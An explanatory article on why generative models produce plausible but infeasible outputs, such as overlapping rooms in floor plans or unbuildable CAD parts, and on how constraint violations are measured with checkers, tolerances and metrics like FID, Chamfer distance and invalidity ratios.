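# Plausible but infeasible: how generative models break hard constraints, and how violations are found

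## What separates an output that looks right from one that is feasible?

Generative models are trained on large collections of text, images or designs to produce new ones. They first succeeded with prose and pictures, where a reader or viewer decides whether the result is good enough. Architects, engineers, chemists and programmers now also use them to propose floor plans, machine parts, molecules, crystals and software, which must obey some rules without exception. An output can closely resemble real examples and still break one of those rules.

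A floor plan can look right and still be impossible to build. For example, a plan might divide a building 8 m wide and 3 m deep into two rooms that each run its full depth. Measured along the front wall from one corner, room A runs from 0 to 4 m and room B from 3.9 to 8 m. The rooms overlap in a strip 0.1 m wide, so both include the same 0.3 square metres of floor. On a 1:100 drawing the strip is 1 mm wide, about as thick as a heavy pen line, and the plan looks like two ordinary rooms side by side. But no builder can follow it as drawn, because the wall between the rooms would have to stand at 4 m for A and at 3.9 m for B. The room areas, 12 and 12.3 square metres, also add up to more than the building's 24.

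### Hard constraints and the feasible set

The rule against overlap is a hard constraint, which means an output either meets it, within any stated tolerance, or breaks it. An output is feasible when it meets every hard constraint that applies to the task. The feasible set contains all such outputs.

Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints*, write this down with a violation score. For a candidate output x, the score viol(x) is zero when x breaks no rule, and it grows with the size of the breach. The feasible set is then

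F = {x : viol(x) = 0}.

For the two rooms, the score can be the area counted twice, which is 0.3 square metres. The score can take a range of values, but a plan is either in F or not, so overlaps of 0.3 and 3 square metres both put a plan outside it. Zhao and colleagues study tangrams, puzzles in which seven flat pieces have to form one connected figure without overlapping. A single violation invalidates the whole figure, even if six pieces are well placed and only the seventh overlaps its neighbour. Banad and Sharif (2026) make the same point in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* about photomasks, the templates that transfer a circuit pattern onto a chip. A mask that is 95 per cent valid has to be discarded, whereas a picture that is 95 per cent photorealistic is still usable.

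Hard constraints differ in where they come from and in how much effort they take to check. Geometric constraints concern shape and position. The overlapping rooms break one, as does a room outline that fails to close, and arithmetic on the coordinates is enough to find either fault. Physical constraints follow from how matter behaves, as when a bracket must carry its load or two unbonded atoms must keep a minimum distance. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, list both colliding components and load-bearing capacity among the restrictions on a car or aircraft part, although a collision shows up in the geometry alone and checking a load usually requires calculating stresses. Banad and Sharif point out that in chip manufacturing, the necessary simulations take too much computation to run on every candidate.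 Logical constraints concern symbols and references. For example, a program must not multiply two pieces of text as if they were numbers, and it cannot load a software library that does not exist. A compiler or a look-up in a package index can catch many such errors. These categories can overlap. A test for clashing atoms is also arithmetic on coordinates, but the minimum distance comes from chemistry.

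### Preferences, conventions and tolerances

Much of what people want from a design is a preference rather than a hard constraint. *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2008) uses the example of a university timetable. No teacher can take two classes at the same hour, and a class has to fit in its room. A teacher may also wish to keep Fridays free, and the university may like to fill its smaller rooms first. The paper treats a constraint as a relation that holds or fails, whereas a preference can be satisfied to different degrees. If the timetabler enters every wish as a constraint, there may be no timetable that satisfies them all. The software may also trade away a constraint that was entered as a wish. The sensible order is to find the timetables that meet all the hard requirements and then choose among them by preference.

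*CODS* (2025), a theoretical model of computational design, allows for both hard constraints that are intrinsic to the kind of object and ones that a user adds. A client who insists on a total area of 24 square metres, for example, adds a constraint that applies only to that plan. *Assured Autonomy*, by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), draws a related distinction for AI systems that route vehicles or allocate stock. It separates semantic constraints, which regulate attributes such as style or category, from structural ones, such as capacity limits and the conservation of flow. According to the paper, an action that breaks a capacity limit is impossible to carry out, not just lower in quality.

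Conventions are harder to classify because they can look like rules. In *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, Shao (2026) wanted to test the shapes of rooms in generated apartments but found no limit in the model building codes on how elongated a room may be. Shao therefore took the limits from built apartments, setting each of two shape checks so that it alone fails 5 per cent of them. One of the failures is a kitchen in a Swiss apartment, 1.30 m wide and 4.57 m long. Its short side is 0.285 of its long side, below the kitchen threshold of 0.304. Because the kitchen exists, its failure is what later sections call a false rejection, the refusal of an acceptable output. Shao accordingly describes the shape checks as tests of convention, not validity. By contrast, the International Residential Code, an American model code, sets a minimum horizontal room dimension of 7 feet (2.13 m), which is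 a hard constraint for the rooms it covers wherever the code is in force. Whether a narrow room is a violation or merely unusual can therefore depend on where it is built.

A check with a tolerance still ends in a pass or a fail, but a stated amount of deviation counts as a pass. BRANZ's *Tolerances tables*, a reference page from New Zealand's building research organisation, list a tolerance of 15 mm for a building's location relative to its position on the site plan. The overlap between rooms A and B is 100 mm wide, more than six times as much. Even a smaller overlap would not be covered, because a builder's tolerance applies to differences between the drawing and the finished building. It assumes that the drawing gives one position for each wall, whereas this drawing gives two.

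Checks on the drawing itself need a tolerance for a more mathematical reason. If the rule is that B must begin exactly where A ends, only one position for B satisfies it, and a generator that places B by a continuous random process will practically never hit that position exactly. *GLUE* (2025), a paper on coordinating several design generators, describes such equality constraints as sets of zero measure, which means that they take up no volume in the space of possible designs, and uses tolerances as one of its remedies. Zhao and colleagues include a tolerance ε in their definition by admitting every x with viol(x) ≤ ε. Shao's overlap test for floor plans permits an overlap of one millionth of the floor area. For the 24 square metres of the example, that is 24 square millimetres, enough to absorb rounding in the coordinates but far too little to let a misplaced wall pass. Shao also tried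 a looser tolerance of 0.1 square metres, which the two-room plan would also fail. Somebody needs to set ε according to the purpose of the design before looking at the outputs, because raising it until a favoured plan passes turns the constraint into a preference.

### Specifications and checkers

To test anything, somebody has to write the rules down. A specification is the written list of requirements, and a checker is a program that tests one output against explicit rules and returns pass or fail. The part of a checker that deals with two rectangular rooms is short. The width of any overlap is the smaller of the two right-hand edges minus the larger of the two left-hand edges:

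min(4, 8) − max(0, 3.9) = 4 − 3.9 = 0.1 m.

The same calculation in the other direction gives min(3, 3) − max(0, 0) = 3 m. Both numbers are positive, so the rooms overlap, and their product is the overlap area of 0.3 square metres. This exceeds the checker's tolerance of 24 square millimetres, so it returns fail. If either number were zero or negative, the rooms would at most touch.

This program would pass a corrected plan in which room B has no door. Real specifications have similar but larger gaps. In *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026) check whether a plan is readable as structured data, whether rooms overlap, whether the right rooms connect and how far the total area is from the request. They call these measures "necessary but not sufficient" and say they don't cover circulation, escape routes,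 accessibility, daylight, structure or local building codes. Shao's checker also leaves out corridor layout and the clear width of doors.

One failed check is enough to rule out an output, provided the rule is hard and the checker implements it correctly. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the output meets the requirements that someone thought to write down and was able to test.

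An output is plausible when it resembles real examples closely enough to convince a viewer or score well on a similarity measure. A feasible output need not be plausible. For example, an apartment divided into equal strips could meet every requirement of a short specification, but few people would take it for a home. Outputs that are plausible but infeasible are more troublesome. Lara and colleagues report that after the first stage of training, their model drew plausible floor plans whose rooms still overlapped.

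### How diffusion models and language models generate

A diffusion model generates an output by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, a program takes a real example, such as the corner coordinates of every room in an existing plan, and adds a known amount of random noise to each number. A neural network estimates the noise from the scrambled numbers, and the program adjusts the network to reduce its error. After many rounds, the network can estimate how to shift a set of scrambled numbers toward a realistic plan. To generate a new plan, the system starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, sometimes a thousand times, shifting all the numbers a little at each step. Zhao and colleagues stress that the variables of the design emerge together. In the two-room plan, the right edge of A and the left edge of B are separate numbers that both settle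 near 4 m, and no step in the basic procedure checks whether they have crossed.

A language model produces its output in sequence. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. From all the tokens so far, the network calculates a probability for every possible next token; the system picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Floor plans fit this scheme once somebody writes the coordinates out as text. Lara and colleagues did so with Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and first trained it on real plans to minimise

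−Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

Here x is the client's request, yₜ is the t-th token of the real plan, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token. The sum is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the real plan. If B starts at 4.0 in the real plan and the model gives 3.9 a higher probability, the sum rises, but it would also rise if the real plan contained an unexpected room name. The sum has no term for the floor area that two rooms share.

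In both cases the model trains on examples, so it is exposed to the rules only as far as the examples reflect them. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (2026) formalizes the aim: all the real data lie inside the constraint set, and the model's outputs should concentrate there too while matching the data's distribution. Ordinary training optimizes only the match to the distribution and relies on that match to satisfy the constraints.

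How well a model learns a rule from its training examples depends on how exact the rule is. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on simple synthetic pictures of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. In every training picture, the sun and the shadow were on opposite sides of the pole, and the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lay on a straight line. Of 2,000 generated pictures, about 30 per cent lacked a recognisable element. Among the rest, only one had the shadow on the wrong side, but the shadow lengths did not follow the straight-line rule accurately. The model had learned the rough rule but not the exact one, although every training picture followed both. The experiment used small models and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and it does not provide an error rate for the large systems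 of late 2026.

Developers can add the rule at a later stage. After training their model on examples, Lara and colleagues trained it again with a reward of zero for any plan with overlapping rooms. This is a verifiable reward, which means that a checker computes it instead of a person judging the output. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (2026) describes a wider move in engineering towards generators that account for constraints and feasibility as well as the look of past designs.

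### Three questions for the evidence

The two-room plan shows what a violation is, but a single example can't show how often generators break hard constraints. Measuring that requires audits of many outputs, each with a stated specification and tolerance.

At drawing scale, the strip between A and B is a millimetre wide, and a person comparing plans for realism has little reason to measure it. An AI judge, a language or vision-language model that grades outputs on request, may do better, or it may also accept the plan because it looks right. The checker finds the overlap immediately if someone has included the rule.

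Repairing a plan can remove violations. Here, moving the left wall of room B to 4 m would remove the overlap and reduce the room's area by 0.3 square metres. The plan would then be feasible unless the client had asked for a room of 12.3 square metres.

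## Why do generative models break rules that their training examples obey?

A model that perfectly matched the distribution of its training examples would never break a rule that all of them obey. If no floor plan in the training set has overlapping rooms, such a model would give overlapping rooms zero probability. Violations must therefore come from the trained model's failure to match that distribution exactly.

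A diffusion model with a perfect denoiser for a finite collection can only return items from that collection, as Kamb and Ganguli explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024). Such a model would be useless for generating new designs. At each step, the perfect denoiser pulls the noisy sample towards the training examples, most strongly towards those most likely to have produced it when noise was added. As the sample gets closer to one example, that example's share of the pull grows, until the sample matches it. Anything new that a diffusion model produces, including every valid new design, therefore comes from imperfect denoising. Some of these new samples satisfy the constraints and others break them, for several reasons that can act together.

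### Small violations cost little in training

The usual training loss for a diffusion model is the squared error of the network's noise estimate, summed over all the numbers in the design. At a given noise level, this is a fixed multiple of the squared error in the design itself. In the two-room plan, suppose the training example has room A ending and room B starting at 4 m. An estimate that starts B at 3.9 m but still ends A at 4 m makes the rooms overlap. Only one number is off by 0.1 m, so the squared error is 0.01. An estimate that moves the whole wall to 4.1 m is still feasible, but two numbers are off by 0.1 m, so the squared error is 0.02. The infeasible plan therefore has half the loss of the feasible one.

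A language model's loss penalises violations just as weakly. Suppose a model matches the distribution of real plans exactly, except that it puts 5 per cent of its probability on plans with overlaps. The probability of every real plan is then 5 per cent too low, which adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the loss for a whole plan. For a plan of 500 tokens, that is 0.0001 per token. Training may reduce the loss more by improving guesses at room names than by removing the last overlaps.

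Similarity scores can also miss rule violations. Han and colleagues found wrong shadows and mismatched mirror reflections in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev, two image generators with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Both models score well on FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

Han and colleagues argue that the training objective is incompatible with exact rules. They prove that when a two-layer network is trained with the usual loss on artificial images in which the sizes of two patches always add up to one, its error on this rule does not vanish. But the network in the proof processes each patch separately, so its correction to one patch cannot depend on the size of the other. The result may be due more to that restriction than to the objective.

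### Smooth networks fill the gaps between allowed values

Suppose that every door in the training plans is either 800 or 900 mm wide, and that both widths are equally common. If x is such a width with noise of standard deviation σ added, the best possible estimate of the original, in millimetres, is

850 + 50 · tanh(50(x − 850)/σ²),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Early in generation, when σ is 50 mm, the curve is gentle, and a noisy value of 851 gives an estimate of 851. Near the end, when σ is 2 mm, the curve is almost a step. A value of 849 gives 800, and a value of 851 gives 900.

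Neural networks have trouble learning such steep steps and tend to learn smoother curves. Suppose the network's curve climbs from 800 to 900 over a range of 20 mm around the midpoint. A value of 852 mm then gives an estimate of 860 mm, and a sample still at 852 mm at the last step comes out as an 860 mm door, which no training plan contains. In the extreme case, a purely linear network learns only a bell curve with the right mean and spread, according to work reviewed in *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026). For the doors, that curve peaks at 850 mm, halfway between the two allowed widths.

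*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studies mode interpolation, in which a model generates values between the clusters, or modes, where its training data concentrate. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves, centred on 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then generated 100 million samples. Some fell between the clusters, where there was practically no training data. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed in the wider gap. More training data and more denoising steps also reduced the number of stray samples.

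The data were simple enough that Aithal and colleagues could also calculate the exact denoising function. When they used it in place of the network and kept the sampling procedure the same, the stray samples disappeared, so the network's smooth approximation must have caused them.

They then trained a model on images in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each had their own column and appeared with probability one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5 per cent of the generated ones did. The interpolation showed up in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lay between images with a square near the top and images with one near the bottom. The images with two squares were not pixel-by-pixel averages of training images. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with extra or missing fingers. Mode interpolation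 is a more tentative explanation here, because no exact denoiser is available for comparison, and Aithal and colleagues present it as a possible explanation for extra fingers in large image generators.

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that interpolation can also be what the user wants. In one experiment that Han and colleagues cite, a model trained on portraits with and without clear smiles produced mild smiles. A face with a mild smile is valid, but an 850 mm door breaks a specification that allows only 800 and 900 mm.

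Regenwetter and colleagues observe that invalid engineering designs tend to lie very close to valid ones, so models that generate engineering designs may be especially likely to break constraints. In their experiments, a model trained on 30,000 valid ship hulls produced valid hulls only 6 per cent of the time. It is unclear from this figure how much of the failure was due to interpolation rather than other causes.

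### Exact rules are thin targets

A tolerance makes it possible to meet a rule that demands exact agreement, but meeting it can still be unlikely, especially if a design has many such rules. For example, a floor plan might have ten junctions where two walls should meet to within 1 mm, and the generator might make an independent Gaussian error at each one, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A junction closes if its error is less than half a standard deviation in either direction, which has a probability of 0.383. All ten close with probability 0.383¹⁰, or roughly one plan in 15,000. A 2 mm error is invisible on a 1:100 drawing, where it is only 0.02 mm wide.

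The joint probability depends steeply on the size of the error:

| Standard deviation of the error | One junction closes | All ten close |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.38 | 0.00007 |
| 1 mm | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 mm | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 mm | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

Independence is a strong assumption. If the whole row of walls had shifted together, all ten errors would be the same, and the plan would pass with probability 0.38. Real generators probably fall between independent errors and identical ones.

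The synthetic pictures of Han and colleagues show how rarely an approximate model satisfies an exact rule. In their task with the sun, the pole and the shadow, only 10 of 2,000 generated pictures came within 1 per cent of the correct proportions, and none of the 10 was a copy of a training picture. In another task, every training picture showed two touching circles, one with a radius √2 times that of the other. The generated circles always differed in size, as they should, but the ratio of their radii was further from the rule than the shadow proportions were. The researchers suspect that this rule was harder because positions in the image don't indicate it.

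### A limit that almost every output exceeded

An upper limit should be easier to respect than an exact value, because everything below it is allowed. *EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two engineering tasks: distributing material in a loaded beam and placing conductive material to carry heat away. In both, the material could fill no more than a stated share of the area.

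They trained a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce designs that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Both models received the limit as an input. The diffusion model exceeded it in 99.8 per cent of the beams and all the heat-conduction designs, and the GAN in 68 and 75 per cent respectively. Another GAN, which did not receive the limit, exceeded it in 94 and 96 per cent. Yet the diffusion model's designs tended to look more detailed and better structured than the GANs' blurrier ones.

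Felten and colleagues write that it is "unclear why" the diffusion model violates the limit almost every time. They warn against overinterpreting the result, because they did no extensive tuning and trained each model only ten times.

The violations may come partly from how the training beams were made. The optimisation problem used to produce them requires each beam to use exactly the permitted amount of material, and the later check fails any beam that uses more. The training examples therefore sit at the limit, where even the smallest error upwards is a violation. But if errors were equally likely in both directions, about half the generated beams would pass. Something must also push the outputs towards too much material, and the experiments do not show what it is.

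Diffusion models do not fail on every task in EngiBench. The simulation software could not process 3.4 per cent of a diffusion model's aerofoils (wing cross-sections), compared with 30 per cent of a standard GAN's, usually because the outline had a break in it. Part of the diffusion model's advantage came from producing very similar aerofoils repeatedly.

### Local processing misses global rules

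Some rules concern the whole output, such as the number of legs on a pair of trousers or the number of kitchens in an apartment. A network that works on small neighbourhoods can get every detail right and still break these rules.

Kamb and Ganguli developed a theory of this for convolutional networks, which compute each pixel's update from the pixels around it and apply the same calculation everywhere in the image. They worked out the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It pulls each patch of the image towards the training patches it most resembles. Distant patches can be pulled towards different training images, so the result is a mosaic of pieces that fit their immediate surroundings.

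The simplest example has only two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white. If the neighbourhood is 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel in a finished image must have the majority colour of its neighbourhood. An image with a black left half and a white right half meets this condition, because a white pixel on the border between the halves has six white pixels in its neighbourhood, counting itself, and three black ones. Both training images obeyed the rule that a picture has a single colour, but the local denoiser cannot enforce it.

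The theory also predicts the images that trained networks generate. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a convolutional network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. On four standard sets of small images, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted models, where 1 is a perfect match. On pictures of clothing, both the formula and the networks produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. The networks use a wide area around each pixel at first, but in the late steps that area shrinks to less than about five pixels. Parts of the image further apart than that turn into legs or sleeves independently, so the image can end up with the wrong number of them.

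Kamb and Ganguli's explanation of surplus limbs differs from mode interpolation but is compatible with it. Theirs is more precise but covers a narrower class of models. Many diffusion models also contain self-attention layers, which let any part of an image influence any other. For one such model, the median r² fell to 0.77, and its pictures often showed a coherent object where the theory predicted only a mosaic. *The two clocks and the innovation window* also cites evidence that a final self-attention layer helps organise local features into a coherent layout.

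Trigram language models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, had a similar limitation because they predicted each word from only the two before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and likewise "his mind". Its error rate over the pair is therefore at least one half. Modern language models use far more of the preceding text and avoid this particular mistake.

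Locality cannot fully explain why generated floor plans break rules. An overlap between neighbouring rooms is a local fault, and many systems that write plans as coordinates can relate each coordinate to all the others.

### If a model cannot tell valid from invalid

Kalai and colleagues also offer an argument that does not depend on the type of network. It links the share of invalid outputs that a model generates to how well the same model would classify outputs as valid or invalid.

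Call the set of valid outputs V and the set of errors E. The test for the classifier is an equal mixture of real training examples and errors drawn at random from E. The classifier accepts an output if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. It can go wrong in two ways:

- It may accept an error. The model then generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds directly to its rate of invalid outputs.
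- It may reject a valid example, because the model gives that example too little probability. The missing probability has to go somewhere. If the model is calibrated, meaning that the outputs above the threshold have the right total probability, it stays below the threshold. Few valid outputs are available there to absorb it, so most of it goes to errors.

Adding up both cases gives

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

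Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are invalid, err_IIV is the classifier's error rate on the "Is it valid?" test, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For example, if the classifier is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, possible invalid outputs outnumber valid ones by a thousand to one, and δ is 0.01, then at least 18.9 per cent of the model's outputs are invalid.

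The proof assumes a finite set of possible outputs and training data without errors. It also depends on the random choice of errors and on calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, but later training stages can raise it again. They stress that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no such later training. A model that always answers "I don't know" or recites its training data makes no errors. The forerunner of this work, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), starts from the simpler observation that a language model that gives every string some probability must occasionally produce a false one, so the interesting question is how often this happens.

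The theorem applies to a language model that writes coordinates to a fixed number of digits, because its set of possible outputs is finite, but the bound may be very weak. If E contains every possible invalid plan, a random error is likely to be a jumble of rooms that any decent model would reject, and err_IIV is close to zero. The bound is strong only if E is limited to near misses, such as plans with a 0.1 m overlap, and the model's probabilities fail to separate these from valid plans. The theorem as stated does not cover a diffusion model that works with continuous coordinates, because its set of possible outputs is not finite.

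The paper's strongest results concern facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because nothing else in the data helps it to guess. In contrast, a short calculation from the coordinates of two rooms shows whether they overlap, so a sufficiently good model could learn it. Geometry is closer to another of the paper's examples, counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, goes through the letters and arrives at the correct answer, 1.

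Regenwetter and colleagues make a similar connection without the theorem. They argue that learning a constraint from valid designs alone is like training a classifier on only one of its two classes. They therefore add invalid designs to the training data, a remedy discussed in a later section.

### Would larger models cure the problem?

Banad and Sharif argue that a model trained to match past chip layouts will produce layouts that look like past ones, and that neither more data nor a larger model will change this "because the underlying objective is wrong". They add that chip manufacturers' data are scarce, seldom shared and quickly out of date, which limits how far anyone could scale up. They base their argument about scaling on reasoning and earlier studies of layout generation, and do not compare models of different sizes.

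The argument is strongest for requirements that the training data do not express, such as the limits of a new production process. It is overstated for rules that every example obeys. Regenwetter and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, a model's distribution approaches that of the data as the number of examples grows without limit, so the objective would eventually lead to valid outputs. But real datasets are finite, they argue, and the remaining mismatch between the two distributions produces invalid designs.

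Experiments on data and model design have had mixed results. Aithal and colleagues saw interpolation become rarer as they added training data. Han and colleagues trained on up to 40,000 pictures instead of a few thousand, doubled the image resolution and switched to newer network designs, but their models still learned the rough rules and not the exact ones. *The two clocks and the innovation window* also describes the record on rule learning as mixed. In one study it reviews, diffusion models learned only some of the rules in a set of visual puzzles and had particular difficulty with logical operations such as "and" and "or".

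Comparisons between model generations give more support to the idea that scale helps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the AI Obedience*, asked seven image generators to fill a picture with a single named colour. They argue that scale makes such tasks harder, because larger models develop a tendency towards rich and attractive images that overrides a plain instruction. But in the test's only pair of successive models, the newer one did better overall. The average deviation (0 is perfect) was 0.091 for FLUX.1 and 0.057 for FLUX.2, although two of the five component scores got slightly worse. No model had an average deviation of zero. Newer language models have also improved on MUSE, a computer-aided design benchmark covered in a later section.

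These gains do not show that size was the cause, because developers also change the data, network architecture and training method between generations. Many also add a stage of reinforcement learning, which replaces the objective that Banad and Sharif criticise. If a model improves because a checker rewarded it for valid outputs, as in the floor-plan system of Lara and colleagues, that supports Banad and Sharif's diagnosis. A fair test would vary only size and count violations of an exact rule, but none of these studies does so.

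Such a test would also need designs of realistic complexity. In the calculation with ten wall junctions, halving the error from 2 mm to 1 mm still leaves 98 per cent of plans infeasible, so a real improvement in the model would hardly show in the pass rate. Halving the error again, to 0.5 mm, lets 63 per cent of plans pass, but less than 1 per cent would pass if each had a hundred junctions.

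## How should violations be counted?

Researchers score generators by comparing a set of outputs with a set of real designs, comparing each output with one reference design, or testing each output against explicit rules. Only the rule tests measure feasibility directly, but their results depend on which outputs the researchers count.

### Distance between distributions

The best-known measure of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate it, a program passes all the real and generated pictures through Inception, a neural network trained to classify photographs, and records the network's internal features as lists of numbers. It then works out the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features, which describes how they vary together, for the real pictures (r) and the generated ones (g):

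FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A score of 0 means that the two collections have the same mean and covariance, but their distributions can still differ. If the only feature is door width, the formula becomes (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose half the real doors are 800 mm wide and half are 900 mm, as in the earlier example. Their mean is 850 mm and their standard deviation is 50 mm. A generator that draws widths from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation scores 0, although almost none of its doors has an allowed width.

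FID also doesn't score individual designs, so a designer cannot use it to choose among outputs. Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Statistical Similarity*, add that Inception was trained on images of things like animals and food, so its features may hold little information about engineering structures.

*Boundary-Constrained Diffusion Models for Floorplan Generation* (Stoppani, Bacciu and Mokarizadeh, 2026) compares FID with a score for how well floor plans keep to a given building outline. Lower is better for both. The model with the best FID, 6.80, had a boundary score of 0.06. The paper's own model had a worse FID, 10.74, but a boundary score of 0.04, though the difference in boundary scores is no larger than the reported spread. With longer training, its FID improved from 26 to 10.7, while the variety among plans for the same request fell by about a third. Some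 of that drop was probably harmless, because the earliest plans largely ignored the outline.

### The bicycle frames of 2023

Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues open with two bicycle frames that most distance measures would rank as the closest pair among thousands. One has a small disconnection in its geometry, and under the same load the deflections of the two frames differ by a factor of more than 100.

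The researchers then trained three GANs on about 4,000 valid frames, each described by 37 variables. The first learned only to imitate the data. Training for the second also rewarded structural performance and variety, and training for the third added performance targets and a classifier that estimated whether a frame was valid. The first GAN matched the dataset best. The third matched it less closely but was much better than the others at meeting the constraints. According to MIT News' *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate*, the GAN trained for performance and variety produced frames that were lighter and stronger than existing ones, but also some whose parts overlapped in physically impossible ways.

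*Design Target Achievement Index* (2022), an earlier study of the same kind of frames by two of the researchers, found that only 65.2 per cent of the plain GAN's frames were feasible, compared with 95.9 per cent for the GAN with targets and a classifier. Many of the infeasible frames had tubes with negative wall thickness. Without the classifier, the second GAN's rate fell to 83.2 per cent, so the classifier accounts for only part of the improvement.

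Similarity is still useful because, as Regenwetter and colleagues note, it keeps a model trained on centrifugal pumps from producing another kind of pump. But it does not show that a pump would work.

### Distance to a reference

When each request comes with a known answer, researchers can measure how far the output is from it. In computer-aided design (CAD), the usual choice is the Chamfer distance. A program scatters points over the surfaces of the generated part (P) and the reference part (G), finds each point's nearest neighbour on the other part, and averages the squared distances in both directions:

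CD(P, G) = (1/|P|) Σₚ min_g ‖p − g‖² + (1/|G|) Σ_g minₚ ‖g − p‖².

Small errors that make a part unusable barely change this average. If a part 100 mm long has a hole 0.2 mm too narrow for its bolt, the wall of the hole is 0.1 mm out of place. That is 0.001 of the part's length, or one millionth when squared. Scores are customarily multiplied by 1,000, but even then the error adds at most 0.002. In the main tests that Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Pointer-CAD*, a system that turns text into CAD models, the best median score is about 0.3. They also note that random sampling of the points creates a noise floor, so even identical parts don't score zero.

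The opposite error is to penalise a valid design for differing from the reference. *EXPCONCAD* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a flat plate with two circular through holes that does not specify where the holes should be. A plate with holes in different places from the reference's could meet the request and still have a large Chamfer distance. A correct part that the generator has turned on its side could also have a large distance, so Liu and colleagues also compare each part with 24 rotations of the reference.

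In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five people to judge 125 generated parts. They then calculated how often a measure ranked a part that most judges had accepted above one that most had rejected. Chance would give 50 per cent. Chamfer distance scored 67 per cent, and the share of requirements that a part met in explicit tests scored 85 per cent.

For molecules, the corresponding measure is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). If dᵢ is the distance between atom i in the predicted structure and the same atom in the reference, and there are N atoms, then

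RMSD = √((1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ²).

Suppose 24 of 25 atoms are exactly right and the last is off by 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. That atom could then be in the same place as its neighbour, which is physically impossible. Yet the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) is only 1.5/√25 = 0.3 ångströms.

Graph edit distance compares connections and ignores positions. In a floor plan, each room is a node and each door between two rooms is a link. The distance is the smallest number of nodes and links you have to add, remove or change to turn one graph into the other. If a client asks for two connected rooms, a plan with rooms A and B and a door between them has a distance of zero from the request, even if the rooms overlap by 0.3 square metres.

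### Two ways to calculate an invalidity ratio

A check on each output avoids these problems, but somebody still has to turn the individual results into a rate. CAD papers usually report an invalidity ratio, the share of outputs from which the software cannot build a solid. Qi and colleagues show that two formulas go by this name. They give the formula used for *Text2CAD* (2024), an earlier system that writes a sequence of CAD commands, as

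IR = (N_valid − N_post_build) / N_valid.

N_valid is the number of outputs that are well formed after an automatic clean-up, and N_post_build is the number of those that then build into a solid. For Pointer-CAD and the systems they compare it with, Qi and colleagues use

IR = (N_test − N_build) / N_test,

where N_test is the number of all test cases and N_build the number of outputs that build without any clean-up.

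Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests. After the clean-up, 800 outputs are well formed, and 760 of them build. Without the clean-up, only 700 build. The Text2CAD formula gives (800 − 760)/800 = 5 per cent, and the Pointer-CAD formula gives (1,000 − 700)/1,000 = 30 per cent. Most of the gap comes from the denominator. Counting all 1,000 requests but still allowing the clean-up would give (1,000 − 760)/1,000 = 24 per cent.

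The Text2CAD formula can give a worse model a better score. If the 40 outputs that parsed but did not build had failed to parse instead, N_valid would fall to 760 and the ratio would fall to zero, but the user would still have no part for at least 240 of the 1,000 requests.

Published ratios for Text2CAD itself vary widely. *CAD-Coder* (2025), which describes a competing system, is one of several papers to report one:

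| Reported by | Test requests | Invalidity ratio of Text2CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 200 difficult, loosely worded descriptions | 0% |
| Mallis and colleagues | 200 detailed descriptions | 0.5% |
| *CAD-Coder* | Text2CAD's test set | 3.75% |
| Qi and colleagues | Text2CAD's dataset | 9.58% |
| Qi and colleagues | New descriptions with units and actual dimensions | 30.16% |

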